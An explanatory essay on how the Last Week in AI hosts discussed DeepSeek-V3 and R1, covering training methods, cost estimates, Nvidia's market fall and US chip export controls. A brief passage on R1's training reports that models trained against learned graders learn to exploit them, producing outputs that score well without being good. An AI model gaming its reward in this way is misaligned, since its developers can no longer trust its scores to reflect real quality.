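# Last Week in AI on DeepSeek-R1 and US–China competition, January to February 2025

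## The podcast, its hosts and what DeepSeek had released

*Last Week in AI* is a weekly podcast on which Andrey Kurenkov and Jeremie Harris discuss the week's news in artificial intelligence. In January and February 2025, much of that news came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which is built on V3 and works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone may download and run either model, because DeepSeek published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

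R1 performed nearly as well as o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of V3's training run at under 6 million dollars. Many investors and commentators took this to mean that AI would need fewer expensive chips and that American limits on chip sales to China had failed. The hosts, especially Harris, drew the opposite conclusion on both points.

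### The hosts

Kurenkov studied AI in graduate school and works at a generative AI start-up. Harris is a co-founder of Gladstone AI, a national-security company. He described his work there most fully in Last Week in AI's *AI Computing Hardware* (2025), a two-hour special on chips. Gladstone works on what he calls "WMD level risks" from advanced AI. He said he looks at the field largely through hardware because the company is "so focused on things like export controls" and on how to keep the technology out of China's hands. Gladstone also works with people from special forces and the intelligence agencies to study how attackers might steal models from Western data centres, tamper with models during training or blow up the buildings. It has long worked for the US government.

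So Harris already thought of chips as the thing a government can control before he looked at DeepSeek. His work required him to spend a week on the V3 report, so he saw its importance early. His work also gave him a professional stake in the idea that chips decide the race, which is a reason to trust his confidence on that point slightly less. He told listeners that he has no doctorate in AI or computing and knows what he needs for the security side. Kurenkov said he just uses the chips.

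### The order of the episodes

Kurenkov and Harris discussed V3 in Last Week in AI's *#195* (2025), recorded on 4 January. The show's notes mistakenly give the year as 2024, as do the notes for episode 198. Kurenkov had guest hosts from Latent Space, another AI podcast, for *#197* (2025), which was recorded three days before its release on 20 January, the day R1 came out. He and Harris therefore first discussed R1 together on 31 January, in *#198* (2025), after Nvidia's shares had dropped. They returned to it in *#199* (2025), from 9 February, and in episode 200, from 14 February.

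The hardware special appeared on 29 January. Its show notes are unreliable. They list news items from episode 197, and one copy also credits the Latent Space guests. In the recording, the two speakers introduce themselves as Kurenkov and Harris. They may have recorded the conversation well before R1 was released, since on 4 January Harris was already telling listeners what they would hear "when that hardware episode comes out".

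### What Harris saw in DeepSeek-V3

In episode 195, more than three weeks before the stock market reacted, Harris called V3 "certainly the most important China advance of the year". He thought it was probably also the last quarter's most important AI development for national security. V3 performed on a par with two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek had achieved this on inferior chips. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to satisfy US export rules. Harris called the result "a triumph of engineering", by which he meant that it came from a series of improvements, many of them boring to hear about, rather than one clever idea.

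One of those improvements compressed the memory that the model uses for attention. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token: a key, used to judge how relevant that token is now, and a value, which carries its content. In a long conversation, these take up a lot of memory, and the chip spends much of its time fetching them. DeepSeek's method multiplies each token's internal vector *h* by a matrix that shrinks it, and stores the short result, *c* = *W*₁*h*, with a small extra key for the token's position. The model later rebuilds the full keys and values from *c* with two more matrices.

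*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes in memory per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 7 gigabytes and Llama about 52.

Harris said this used extra computation to reduce memory traffic, and that it suited the H800, which he mistakenly described as having less memory bandwidth than the H100. As he had correctly said a few minutes earlier, Nvidia had slowed the links between chips, which Zhao and colleagues give as 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Saving memory does help with slow links, but indirectly. When a model's layers take up too much memory, engineers can split each layer across several chips, which must then constantly exchange partial results. DeepSeek saved memory throughout, partly by recomputing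 the expanded keys and values during training instead of storing them. It could then leave the layers whole and avoid that traffic between chips.

The other big saving came from using only a small part of the model for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token. In layers made up of small sub-networks, or "experts", one shared expert processes every token, while a router scores 256 others and picks the eight that fit the token best. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

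Routers of this kind tend to overuse a few favourites. The common remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, which, as Harris pointed out, distracts the model from predicting the next word. DeepSeek instead attaches a small adjustable bias to each expert's score and lowers it after any step in which that expert received too many tokens. (It did keep a very weak penalty as well, which Harris left out.)

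The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips, and the H800's slower links made this harder. During training, DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over eight servers with eight chips each. Nvidia had slowed the links inside a server, and DeepSeek made up for some of this by giving every server eight fast network cards. Even so, data moved at about 160 gigabytes a second within a server and 50 between servers. DeepSeek therefore allowed the router to send a token to at most four servers. One copy crosses the network to each server, and the internal links carry it to the right chips. DeepSeek also scheduled the transfers to run while the chips were computing, since otherwise communication would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. Using a few experts per token would have helped on any hardware, but the slow links explain why DeepSeek controlled the routing so carefully.

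### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Harris said on 31 January that anyone who had heard the V3 segment should not have been very surprised by R1. Given a good base model, the remaining step was to find a reinforcement learning routine that worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes that routine, and *Nature* later published a revised version of the paper.

They began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. Developers usually taught models to reason by having them imitate worked solutions, which they often paid people to write. DeepSeek used no worked solutions for R1-Zero. It gave the V3 base model problems with known answers and told it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program compared the final answers to mathematics problems with reference answers and ran code against test cases. The model was rewarded for correct results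 and for correct use of the tags, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and DeepSeek scored each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, while limiting how far the model can drift. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every attempt earns the same reward. Since attempts are scored against each other, DeepSeek also doesn't need the second large network that the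 older standard method uses to estimate how well an attempt is going.

After 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses had also grown much longer, as it increasingly checked its work, tried alternatives and wrote "wait" before going back over a step. Harris found this the most striking result in the paper. The model was rewarded only for correctness, but it had learned to get better answers by using more inference compute (computing power spent while answering).

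That is right about the reward, but the paper also reports that DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so some of the growth depended on the engineers' decision. The base model had also already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit this earlier training with giving the base model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The method seems to have brought out and improved an ability that the base model already partly had.

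Harris thought the achievement was how simple the method was. Other researchers had been training separate models to do the grading. A process reward model, for instance, grades each step of a solution. Researchers can get training data for it by running ten continuations from a given step and counting how many reach the right answer. But such a grader only estimates whether the work is correct, and a model trained against it learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. Guo and colleagues gave the same reason for using fixed rules instead.

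### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because its output was hard to read, it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning (which Harris took as a warning for AI safety), and it did badly at ordinary writing. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the V3 base model and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek first collected a few thousand worked examples, mostly from R1-Zero's solutions. It kept those that were correct and readable, and had people and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. After training on these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek then used the improved model to generate many more solutions, selected the best, and added material on writing and other general tasks. This second set had about 800,000 examples, according to the survey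 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning combined the fixed rules with trained graders for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these graders only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use led the model to exploit them.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a general request.

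| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | A few thousand worked examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | About 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | 79.8 | 87.6 |

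The extra work produced a model that people would want to use, though it scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero in competition mathematics.

R1 scored about as well as o1. On AIME, it scored 79.8%, against the 83% Harris had quoted for o1 in episode 195. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems in published software, R1 scored 49.2%. Harris told listeners that this beat o1 and "tells you everything you need to know", though he had earlier given o1's score as about 49%. The score was also an odd one to choose, since Guo and colleagues list software engineering among R1's weak spots. They explain that the tests run slowly and that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

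Kurenkov qualified Harris's enthusiasm, saying people tend to forget that reinforcement learning works only where there is a way to assign a reward. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, but not in many other kinds of reasoning, and he gave finding one's way around the web as an example. The paper supports his point, since DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Guo and colleagues also say that scaling the method up for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, is an open problem.

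### A three-star review

Episode 198 opened with listener mail. A reviewer on Apple Podcasts had given the show three stars and called the hosts "status quo, young Si Valley bros" who were always behind the curve and always cheerleading, citing the "ironic hardware episode right before" R1. The hardware special actually came out nine days after R1, but the criticism is easy to understand. Kurenkov had closed the special by saying that the only way to scale was "more chips and more compute", while DeepSeek seemed to have caught up with OpenAI using a modest number of less capable chips.

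Kurenkov answered that he had gone back to the V3 segment and that Harris deserved credit for calling the model a huge deal at the time. Harris said he would have the insult printed on a T-shirt, then asked what was supposed to be ironic. He said people had misread what R1 meant for hardware and that the news was "strongly bullish" for it.

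## Did a cheap model mean less demand for Nvidia's chips?

Investors had drawn the opposite conclusion four days before Harris spoke. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which Kurenkov said on Last Week in AI amounted to 600 billion dollars of market value. A Reuters report by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, puts the fall at just under 17% and the loss at 593 billion dollars. This was then the largest one-day loss of value for any company on Wall Street, more than double the previous record, which was also Nvidia's.

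Shares in some companies that supply data centres fell even further. Vertiv, which builds data-centre infrastructure, lost 29.9%, and the power company Vistra lost 28.3%. Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy huge numbers of chips, lost only 2.1% and 4.2%. Investors seem to have expected AI companies to carry on much as before but buy less equipment.

### The case for selling

American companies were spending enormous sums on the assumption that better models need more chips. Harris mentioned that Microsoft was putting 80 billion dollars a year into new data centres. If a small company in Hangzhou could train a model close to the frontier for about 6 million dollars, much of that spending looked unnecessary. Investors had also priced rapid growth into Nvidia's shares, which had risen by about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, to 56 times earnings. At that level, buyers are paying mostly for future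 profits, so even a modest cut in expected growth can justify a steep fall.

Jeffrey Emanuel, a technology entrepreneur and former investor, had published a long essay along these lines two days earlier. The blog post *Did everyone forget about DeepSeek?* (2026) quotes his view that the industry "has been massively overprovisioning compute resources". Willison (2025) explained in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* that Emanuel also pointed to Nvidia's profit margins, which reach 75–90% in some cases and give customers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google a strong reason to design their own chips. New software was also making it easier to run AI on other makers' hardware. If Emanuel was right, Nvidia's profits could shrink even while total demand for computing grew. Harris argued about total demand, so he did not address this possibility.

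### What the 6 million dollars paid for

DeepSeek got its figure for V3 by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows. It first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a breakdown of that cost.

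| Stage | H800 hours | Cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | 5.328 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | 0.238 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | 0.010 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 0.202 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | 0.010 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | 0.082 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | 5.870 |

DeepSeek's report that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar estimate of 2.9 × 10²⁴ and converts it to 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. This doesn't prove that the figure is true, but it could be true without a secret breakthrough or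 a secret stock of chips.

The mistake was to treat the figure as the cost of developing the model. The V3 report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. In *Written Testimony* to a US House of Representatives committee, Allen said these omissions made it unfair to compare the figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies need. (He also said it left out post-training, but the table includes V3's post-training.) Both hosts made the same objection to the headlines.

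### What DeepSeek's hardware cost

Harris contrasted the 6 million dollars with an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, that DeepSeek's servers had cost 1.3 billion. The report he was citing, *DeepSeek Debates* by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), now gives about 1.6 billion. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) also gave SemiAnalysis's figure as 1.3 billion the day after Harris spoke, so he probably quoted it correctly and SemiAnalysis raised it later. But Harris confused matters by saying that much of the money went on running the clusters. The estimate is for capital expenditure, which pays for equipment. Patel and colleagues put the cost of running it at a separate 944 million dollars.

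Patel and colleagues say they are confident that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware. They believe it has access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including the weaker versions for China. Both figures are an outsider's estimates and do not come from DeepSeek's accounts. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies use them for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as for training.

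The estimate therefore covers equipment that serves many purposes for years, while the 6 million dollars covers one job. If the 50,000 chips last four years, they would provide about 1.75 billion chip-hours, and V3's training would take 0.16% of them. The same share of 1.6 billion dollars is about 2.5 million, before electricity and other running costs. Renting costs more because the owner must cover those costs and make a profit, so both figures can be right.

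Harris argued that a company deciding how many Nvidia chips to buy has to consider its whole cluster, not one training run. That is a good reason not to infer Nvidia's future sales from the $6 million. But investors still had reason to worry, because DeepSeek's methods also make experiments cheaper, so a company that only wanted to match DeepSeek could now do it with fewer chips. And even $1.6 billion is only 2% of what Microsoft was spending in a year, although Microsoft's data centres also serve many other companies.

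### Thirty times what?

Harris mainly argued that efficiency makes chips more valuable. He said DeepSeek had matched o1 on about a thirtieth of the budget, which meant that "your GPUs just went up in value 30x at inference time" (GPUs are the kind of chip Nvidia sells). He reasoned that AI companies spend as much as they can afford on computing and take whatever intelligence it buys, so if the same money now buys 30 times more, they have a strong reason to raise more.

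That number blends the cost of training a model, the price of using it and the computing power it needs to answer. For training, Willison repeats an estimate that V3 was about 45 times more efficient than its competitors. The ratio depends heavily on the competitor. Patel and colleagues say Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make the gap about 4 to 18 times. Part of any such gap is also due to the passage of time. They cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, or tenfold according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

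Harris's figure of 30 is closest to the ratio of prices. DeepSeek charged 2.19 dollars per million tokens of R1's output and OpenAI charged 60 dollars for o1's, according to S&P Global, a factor of 27. But prices also depend on the profit a company seeks, and Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek was selling at cost to win users. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) attributes part of the low price to DeepSeek making users wait longer for answers, which lets a provider serve more people with each chip. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model released a month before R1, was even cheaper than R1, so the factor of 27 partly reflects how expensive o1 was.

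Harris's argument depends on how much computing power it takes to produce an equally good answer. Outsiders can't work this out for o1, because OpenAI has not published the model's size. The best-documented comparison is between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, in which V3 needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token in training. But both are general models, and the computing power a reasoning model uses also depends on how many tokens it writes before answering.

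### When cheaper answers raise spending

Even if the model were 30 times cheaper, chip sales would rise only if people used AI much more. A company that buys a million answers at 30 cents each spends $300,000. If the price falls to 1 cent and the company buys 20 million answers, it spends $200,000, still less than before. Its spending rises only if it buys more than 30 million.

More generally, let *p* be the cost of an answer and suppose that use is proportional to *p*^(−ε), where ε measures how strongly people respond to a change in cost. Then:

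total spending ∝ *p* × *p*^(−ε) = *p*^(1−ε)

A fall in cost raises spending only if ε is greater than 1. With ε = 1.2, a 30-fold fall in cost increases use 59-fold, so spending roughly doubles. With ε = 0.8, the same fall increases use 15-fold, so spending halves.

Economists call the first outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Harris invoked it in episode 199 of Last Week in AI, after the bank Morgan Stanley lowered its forecast for shipments of one of Nvidia's newest systems because Microsoft seemed to be planning to focus on efficiency and spend less. Harris told listeners never to bet against the paradox and called demand for intelligence "close to infinite". In effect, he claimed that ε is greater than 1, but he didn't estimate it. He also said the paradox was already playing out.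 The lower forecast doesn't obviously support that, but the show noted that other large companies were still investing heavily.

His account of how AI companies behave doesn't establish the claim either. A company that always spends everything it can raise will buy the same number of chips after an efficiency gain as before, unless the better return persuades investors to give it more. Competition also limits how much an efficiency gain adds to a chip's value. DeepSeek had published its methods, so rivals could copy them and cut their prices. If a chip produces 30 times as many answers but each sells for a thirtieth as much, its owner earns no more than before.

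He made a better argument elsewhere in episode 199. Reasoning models can improve their answers by using more computing power, so if two companies both download R1, the one with ten times the hardware can get better results from it. This gives companies a reason to use more computing power per answer as well as to produce more answers. But the hosts also discussed a test based on radio puzzles in which R1's accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

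Fortune (2025) suggested on the day of the fall that DeepSeek might increase demand for advanced chips, and some evidence for this appeared within days. Patel and colleagues thought the Jevons paradox was "overhyped" but closer to the truth than the idea of a glut. They said DeepSeek's models were already creating demand that affected the prices of H100s and the newer H200s.

### Other explanations for the fall

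Kurenkov also thought the market had overreacted, but he was more cautious than Harris. DeepSeek had shown that a company could train a strong model on weaker chips, so Nvidia might sell fewer of its most expensive ones. He also suspected that the fall reflected an older doubt. He recalled a 2024 blog post about AI's "600 billion" dollar question: companies were investing heavily in infrastructure, but hardly anyone except Nvidia was profiting from it. Investors who already worried about this could have taken DeepSeek as a reason to sell without working out what it meant for chip demand.

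Harris also wondered whether the shares fell because investors had traded on leaked news of tariffs. President Trump had threatened tariffs of up to 100% on semiconductors from Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Harris thought this would justify a crash. By his account, the news came out the day after the shares fell. He called the question "very ambiguous" and offered no evidence of a leak.

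DeepSeek explains the pattern of losses better than the tariff threat does. Vistra and Constellation Energy, which sell electricity in the United States, fell by 28.3% and 20.8%, both more than Nvidia. Expecting a tariff on imported chips would have given investors little reason to sell power companies faster than chipmakers, but expecting fewer data centres would have given them one. Nvidia's shares also recovered a little after the threat became public. The Reuters figures imply that the company was worth about 2.9 trillion dollars after Monday's fall, and Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) put it above 3 trillion by Thursday's close. The recovery is weaker evidence, since a leak of the threat would have lowered the price before the announcement.

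### Chip demand since R1

The drop in demand that investors feared did not come. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, Fortune reported. According to *Did everyone forget about DeepSeek?*, the largest American cloud companies planned more than $600 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, an increase of 36%.

Investors who sold Nvidia because they thought the world would soon need fewer chips were therefore wrong. It is harder to show that Harris was right about the reason, because companies were already planning huge data centres before the shares fell. Trump had announced Stargate, a data-centre project that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle hoped would reach 500 billion dollars, the week before.

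Nvidia has also helped to finance its own sales. Fortune describes sceptics' concerns about Nvidia investing in and financing its customers, mainly OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. These deals could increase chip sales even if greater efficiency had no effect on demand.

Nobody can tell whether efficiency caused the growth without knowing how many chips companies would have bought if AI had stayed expensive. They might have bought fewer, because many uses would not have been worth the cost, or more, because each use would have needed more chips. The rise in spending fits both possibilities. It also doesn't settle Emanuel's argument about profit margins, because Nvidia's customers can spend part of the money on their own chips.

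## Did R1 show that chip export controls were failing or working?

R1 also started an argument about export controls, because a Chinese company had nearly matched OpenAI even though the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In Kurenkov and Harris's *DeepSeek R1 & Janus, Qwen2.5, OpenAI Agents* (2025), the episode of 31 January, Harris applied the same reasoning to the controls as to Nvidia. He argued that each chip could now do far more, which made export controls "even more critical."

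### The case that the controls had failed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because they had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power.

Ben Thompson made the argument in more detail in his newsletter Stratechery. DeepSeek had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, which required writing low-level code. Thompson thought this made sense only for a company limited to H800s. American labs had spent less effort on such savings because they could buy better chips. He concluded that early versions of the ban "seem to have directly led to DeepSeek's innovations". He also thought that the same methods would help on Huawei's chips, and that the ban would in the long run create competitors in an industry the United States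 dominates.

Even so, Thompson thought the United States was justified in keeping chips from China, and that its shrinking lead in software made chips more important. He objected to relying on restrictions instead of competing.

"All in all, the export control was a failure," Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration, and that the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Huang had an interest in opposing the controls, since Nvidia had just written down 5.5 billion dollars of stock after a new licence requirement (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). His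 figures show that Nvidia lost customers, but not that China had as much computing power as it would have had without the controls.

### What more chips would have done for DeepSeek

Harris pointed out that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had complained about access to chips. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a July 2024 interview in which Liang says that money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also estimated that Chinese companies needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training methods, and another factor of two to poorer use of data. DeepSeek was trying to close both gaps. The interview supports Harris's claim that the controls hurt, but it also fits Thompson's claim that scarcity made efficiency worth pursuing.

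Harris's further argument, that more efficient use of chips makes export controls more important, is weaker than it sounds. If DeepSeek's methods make every chip 30 times as productive, they do so for both countries. An American company with ten times the chips still has ten times the computing power, so the controls preserve the same relative lead as before. But if the controls are meant to keep China from reaching a particular dangerous capability, efficiency makes them less effective, because China needs fewer chips to reach it.

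Harris made a better argument about inference in episode 199, *OpenAI's 03-mini, Gemini Thinking, Deep Research, s1* (Kurenkov and Harris, 2025). He said that someone who steals a reasoning model without the data centre does not gain the whole advantage, because whoever has more hardware can run the same model for longer on each problem. He suspected that this also explained why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had begun to speak warmly of open source. Harris called the change a rebalancing and still wanted American labs to guard their models closely.

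This is why he thought Washington should have barred the H20 as well. Nvidia had designed that chip to fall just below the limits, which reduced its value for training more than for answering users. When a model writes a long answer, fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H20 can produce up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 on some inference work. In mid-February Harris told a listener that new rules had already ended H20 sales to China, but that didn't happen until two months later.

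### Amodei's cost curve

Both hosts discussed *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay by Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek. Amodei argued that R1 was roughly what anyone following the costs should have expected.

He began by observing that models improve predictably as companies spend more on training them. Better methods and hardware also keep reducing the cost of any given level of ability. He guessed that it falls about fourfold a year, though Patel and colleagues had attributed a tenfold figure to him. Companies put the savings into better models, so their spending keeps rising. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a developer with a good base model could make large gains by spending a million dollars instead of a hundred thousand. Several companies could therefore produce a good reasoning model in early 2025, but he expected this to end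 once the leaders spent hundreds of millions on reinforcement learning.

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 7 to 10 months earlier for "a few $10M's". If costs fall fourfold a year, they should fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that time. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two, so a model on the trend would cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less than Sonnet. V3's training cost 5.6 million dollars, which puts it on the trend if Sonnet cost between 25 and 35 million. That range fits his description, although he allowed for a larger drop, a factor of eight, by using a full year's fall in costs. The result depends on the factor of two for quality, which is his own judgement of a rival's model.

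Harris called the essay "kind of a banger" and agreed that DeepSeek was slightly behind the curve. Amodei considered it new that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He did not see DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips as a sign of failure, because the controls were not designed to stop a purchase that small. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. He also thought DeepSeek's mix of chips suggested that the controls were "actually working and adapting", since without them it would have had only H100s.

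Amodei and Harris disagreed here more than was apparent from the podcast. Harris said that the controls were "absolutely hitting" DeepSeek. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies, and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. If Amodei was right, R1 is equally poor evidence for Thompson's view and for the claim that the controls had held DeepSeek back.

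### Testing a policy without the alternative

Harris asked how much worse things would have been if DeepSeek had had more hardware, which nobody can observe. The effect of the controls is the difference between the models China has and those it would have had without them, and R1 is evidence only of the models it has. One would expect a strong R1 whether the controls had done nothing or had prevented something stronger.

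R1 also tested an old version of the rules. Allen told Congress that officials had recognised the weakness in the first limits by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to bar the H800. Nvidia's sales to China in the year before the change exceeded 9 billion dollars, though that includes other products. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* adds that the H800 performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. This may be partly due to the engineering that Thompson admired. The first controls therefore did little to lower the quality of DeepSeek's chips, but R1 provides much less evidence about the stricter rules that followed.

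Later evidence can test the controls better than R1 can. If the controls work, Chinese companies with money to spend should still be short of chips, train smaller models than their American rivals, and fall further behind as those rivals install newer hardware. If Chinese factories can make enough chips to cover the shortfall, the controls are failing even if they stop every Nvidia chip at the border.

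### China's money and China's chips

Harris thought China was "for real" as a competitor. The Bank of China had announced a plan to put one trillion yuan into AI infrastructure, which the Western press converted to $137 billion. Harris said the better figure was $240 billion, because a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar buys in America. That was more than double the $100 billion Stargate had actually secured, he said.

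His conversion suits buildings, electricity and engineers' wages. It doesn't suit imported chips, for which a Chinese buyer pays the world price at the market exchange rate. If 60% of the money went on imported equipment, the plan would be worth:

0.6 × 137 + 0.4 × 240 ≈ 178 billion dollars

That is still well above Stargate's secured funding, but less than double it. Neither conversion is reliable for chips made in China, because general price levels are a poor guide to the price of a processor. If export controls bar the sale of chips to a company, it can't buy them at any exchange rate.

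The alternative was AI chips designed by Huawei and made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Harris said SMIC's 7-nanometre process might be good enough to produce useful numbers of chips, depending on its yields (the share of chips that work). According to Stratechery, yields were in doubt because Intel had made comparable chips with the older lithography machines that SMIC used, but could not do so profitably. Amodei was more dismissive and expected that China's own chips would not compete with American ones any time soon.

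Liang seems to have formed a better opinion of Huawei's hardware by 2026. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, describes minutes of a meeting with DeepSeek's investors. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes. According to them, Huawei's newest large system is comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and the main constraint is how many Huawei can produce, which supports Harris's concern about volume.

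### A reporting threshold that V3 would have missed

Export controls are one form of compute governance, which steers AI development through access to computing power. Another is requiring developers to report large training runs, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Harris thought the order had tried to do too much, but he named the reporting requirement as one of its good parts and wondered whether the new administration would bring it back.

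Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six per active parameter per token, which is about one-thirtieth of the reporting threshold. Thompson used a higher figure for operations per token, which gives 4.9 × 10²⁴, or about one-twentieth of the threshold. R1's training took about 5% of the two models' combined chip-hours, so including it barely changes the total. An American developer could have built a model as good as R1 in the same way without having to report it.

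A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, then in about two and a half years, training a model as capable as one that requires 10²⁶ operations today will take only as many operations as V3 did. The count also leaves out the computing power that a reasoning model uses to answer. A government can use such a threshold to learn who is attempting the largest training runs, which is useful if new abilities appear there first, but not to learn who has those abilities two years later. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would also bring in reports on many ordinary models.

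### How the chip rules changed

In mid-February 2025 Harris described one of the Biden administration's last rules, which Trump had kept. It required TSMC to use packaging companies that the US government had approved for chips made with 16-nanometre or finer processes. TSMC makes the processor, but another company may join it to its memory, and TSMC can't be sure where the finished chip goes.

US policy on finished chips moved back and forth. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That October, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero, according to Ma's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). Washington later licensed sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. Yet in July 2026 Jeffrey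 Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. If The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* is right that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, the low volume was not due to a lack of official effort.

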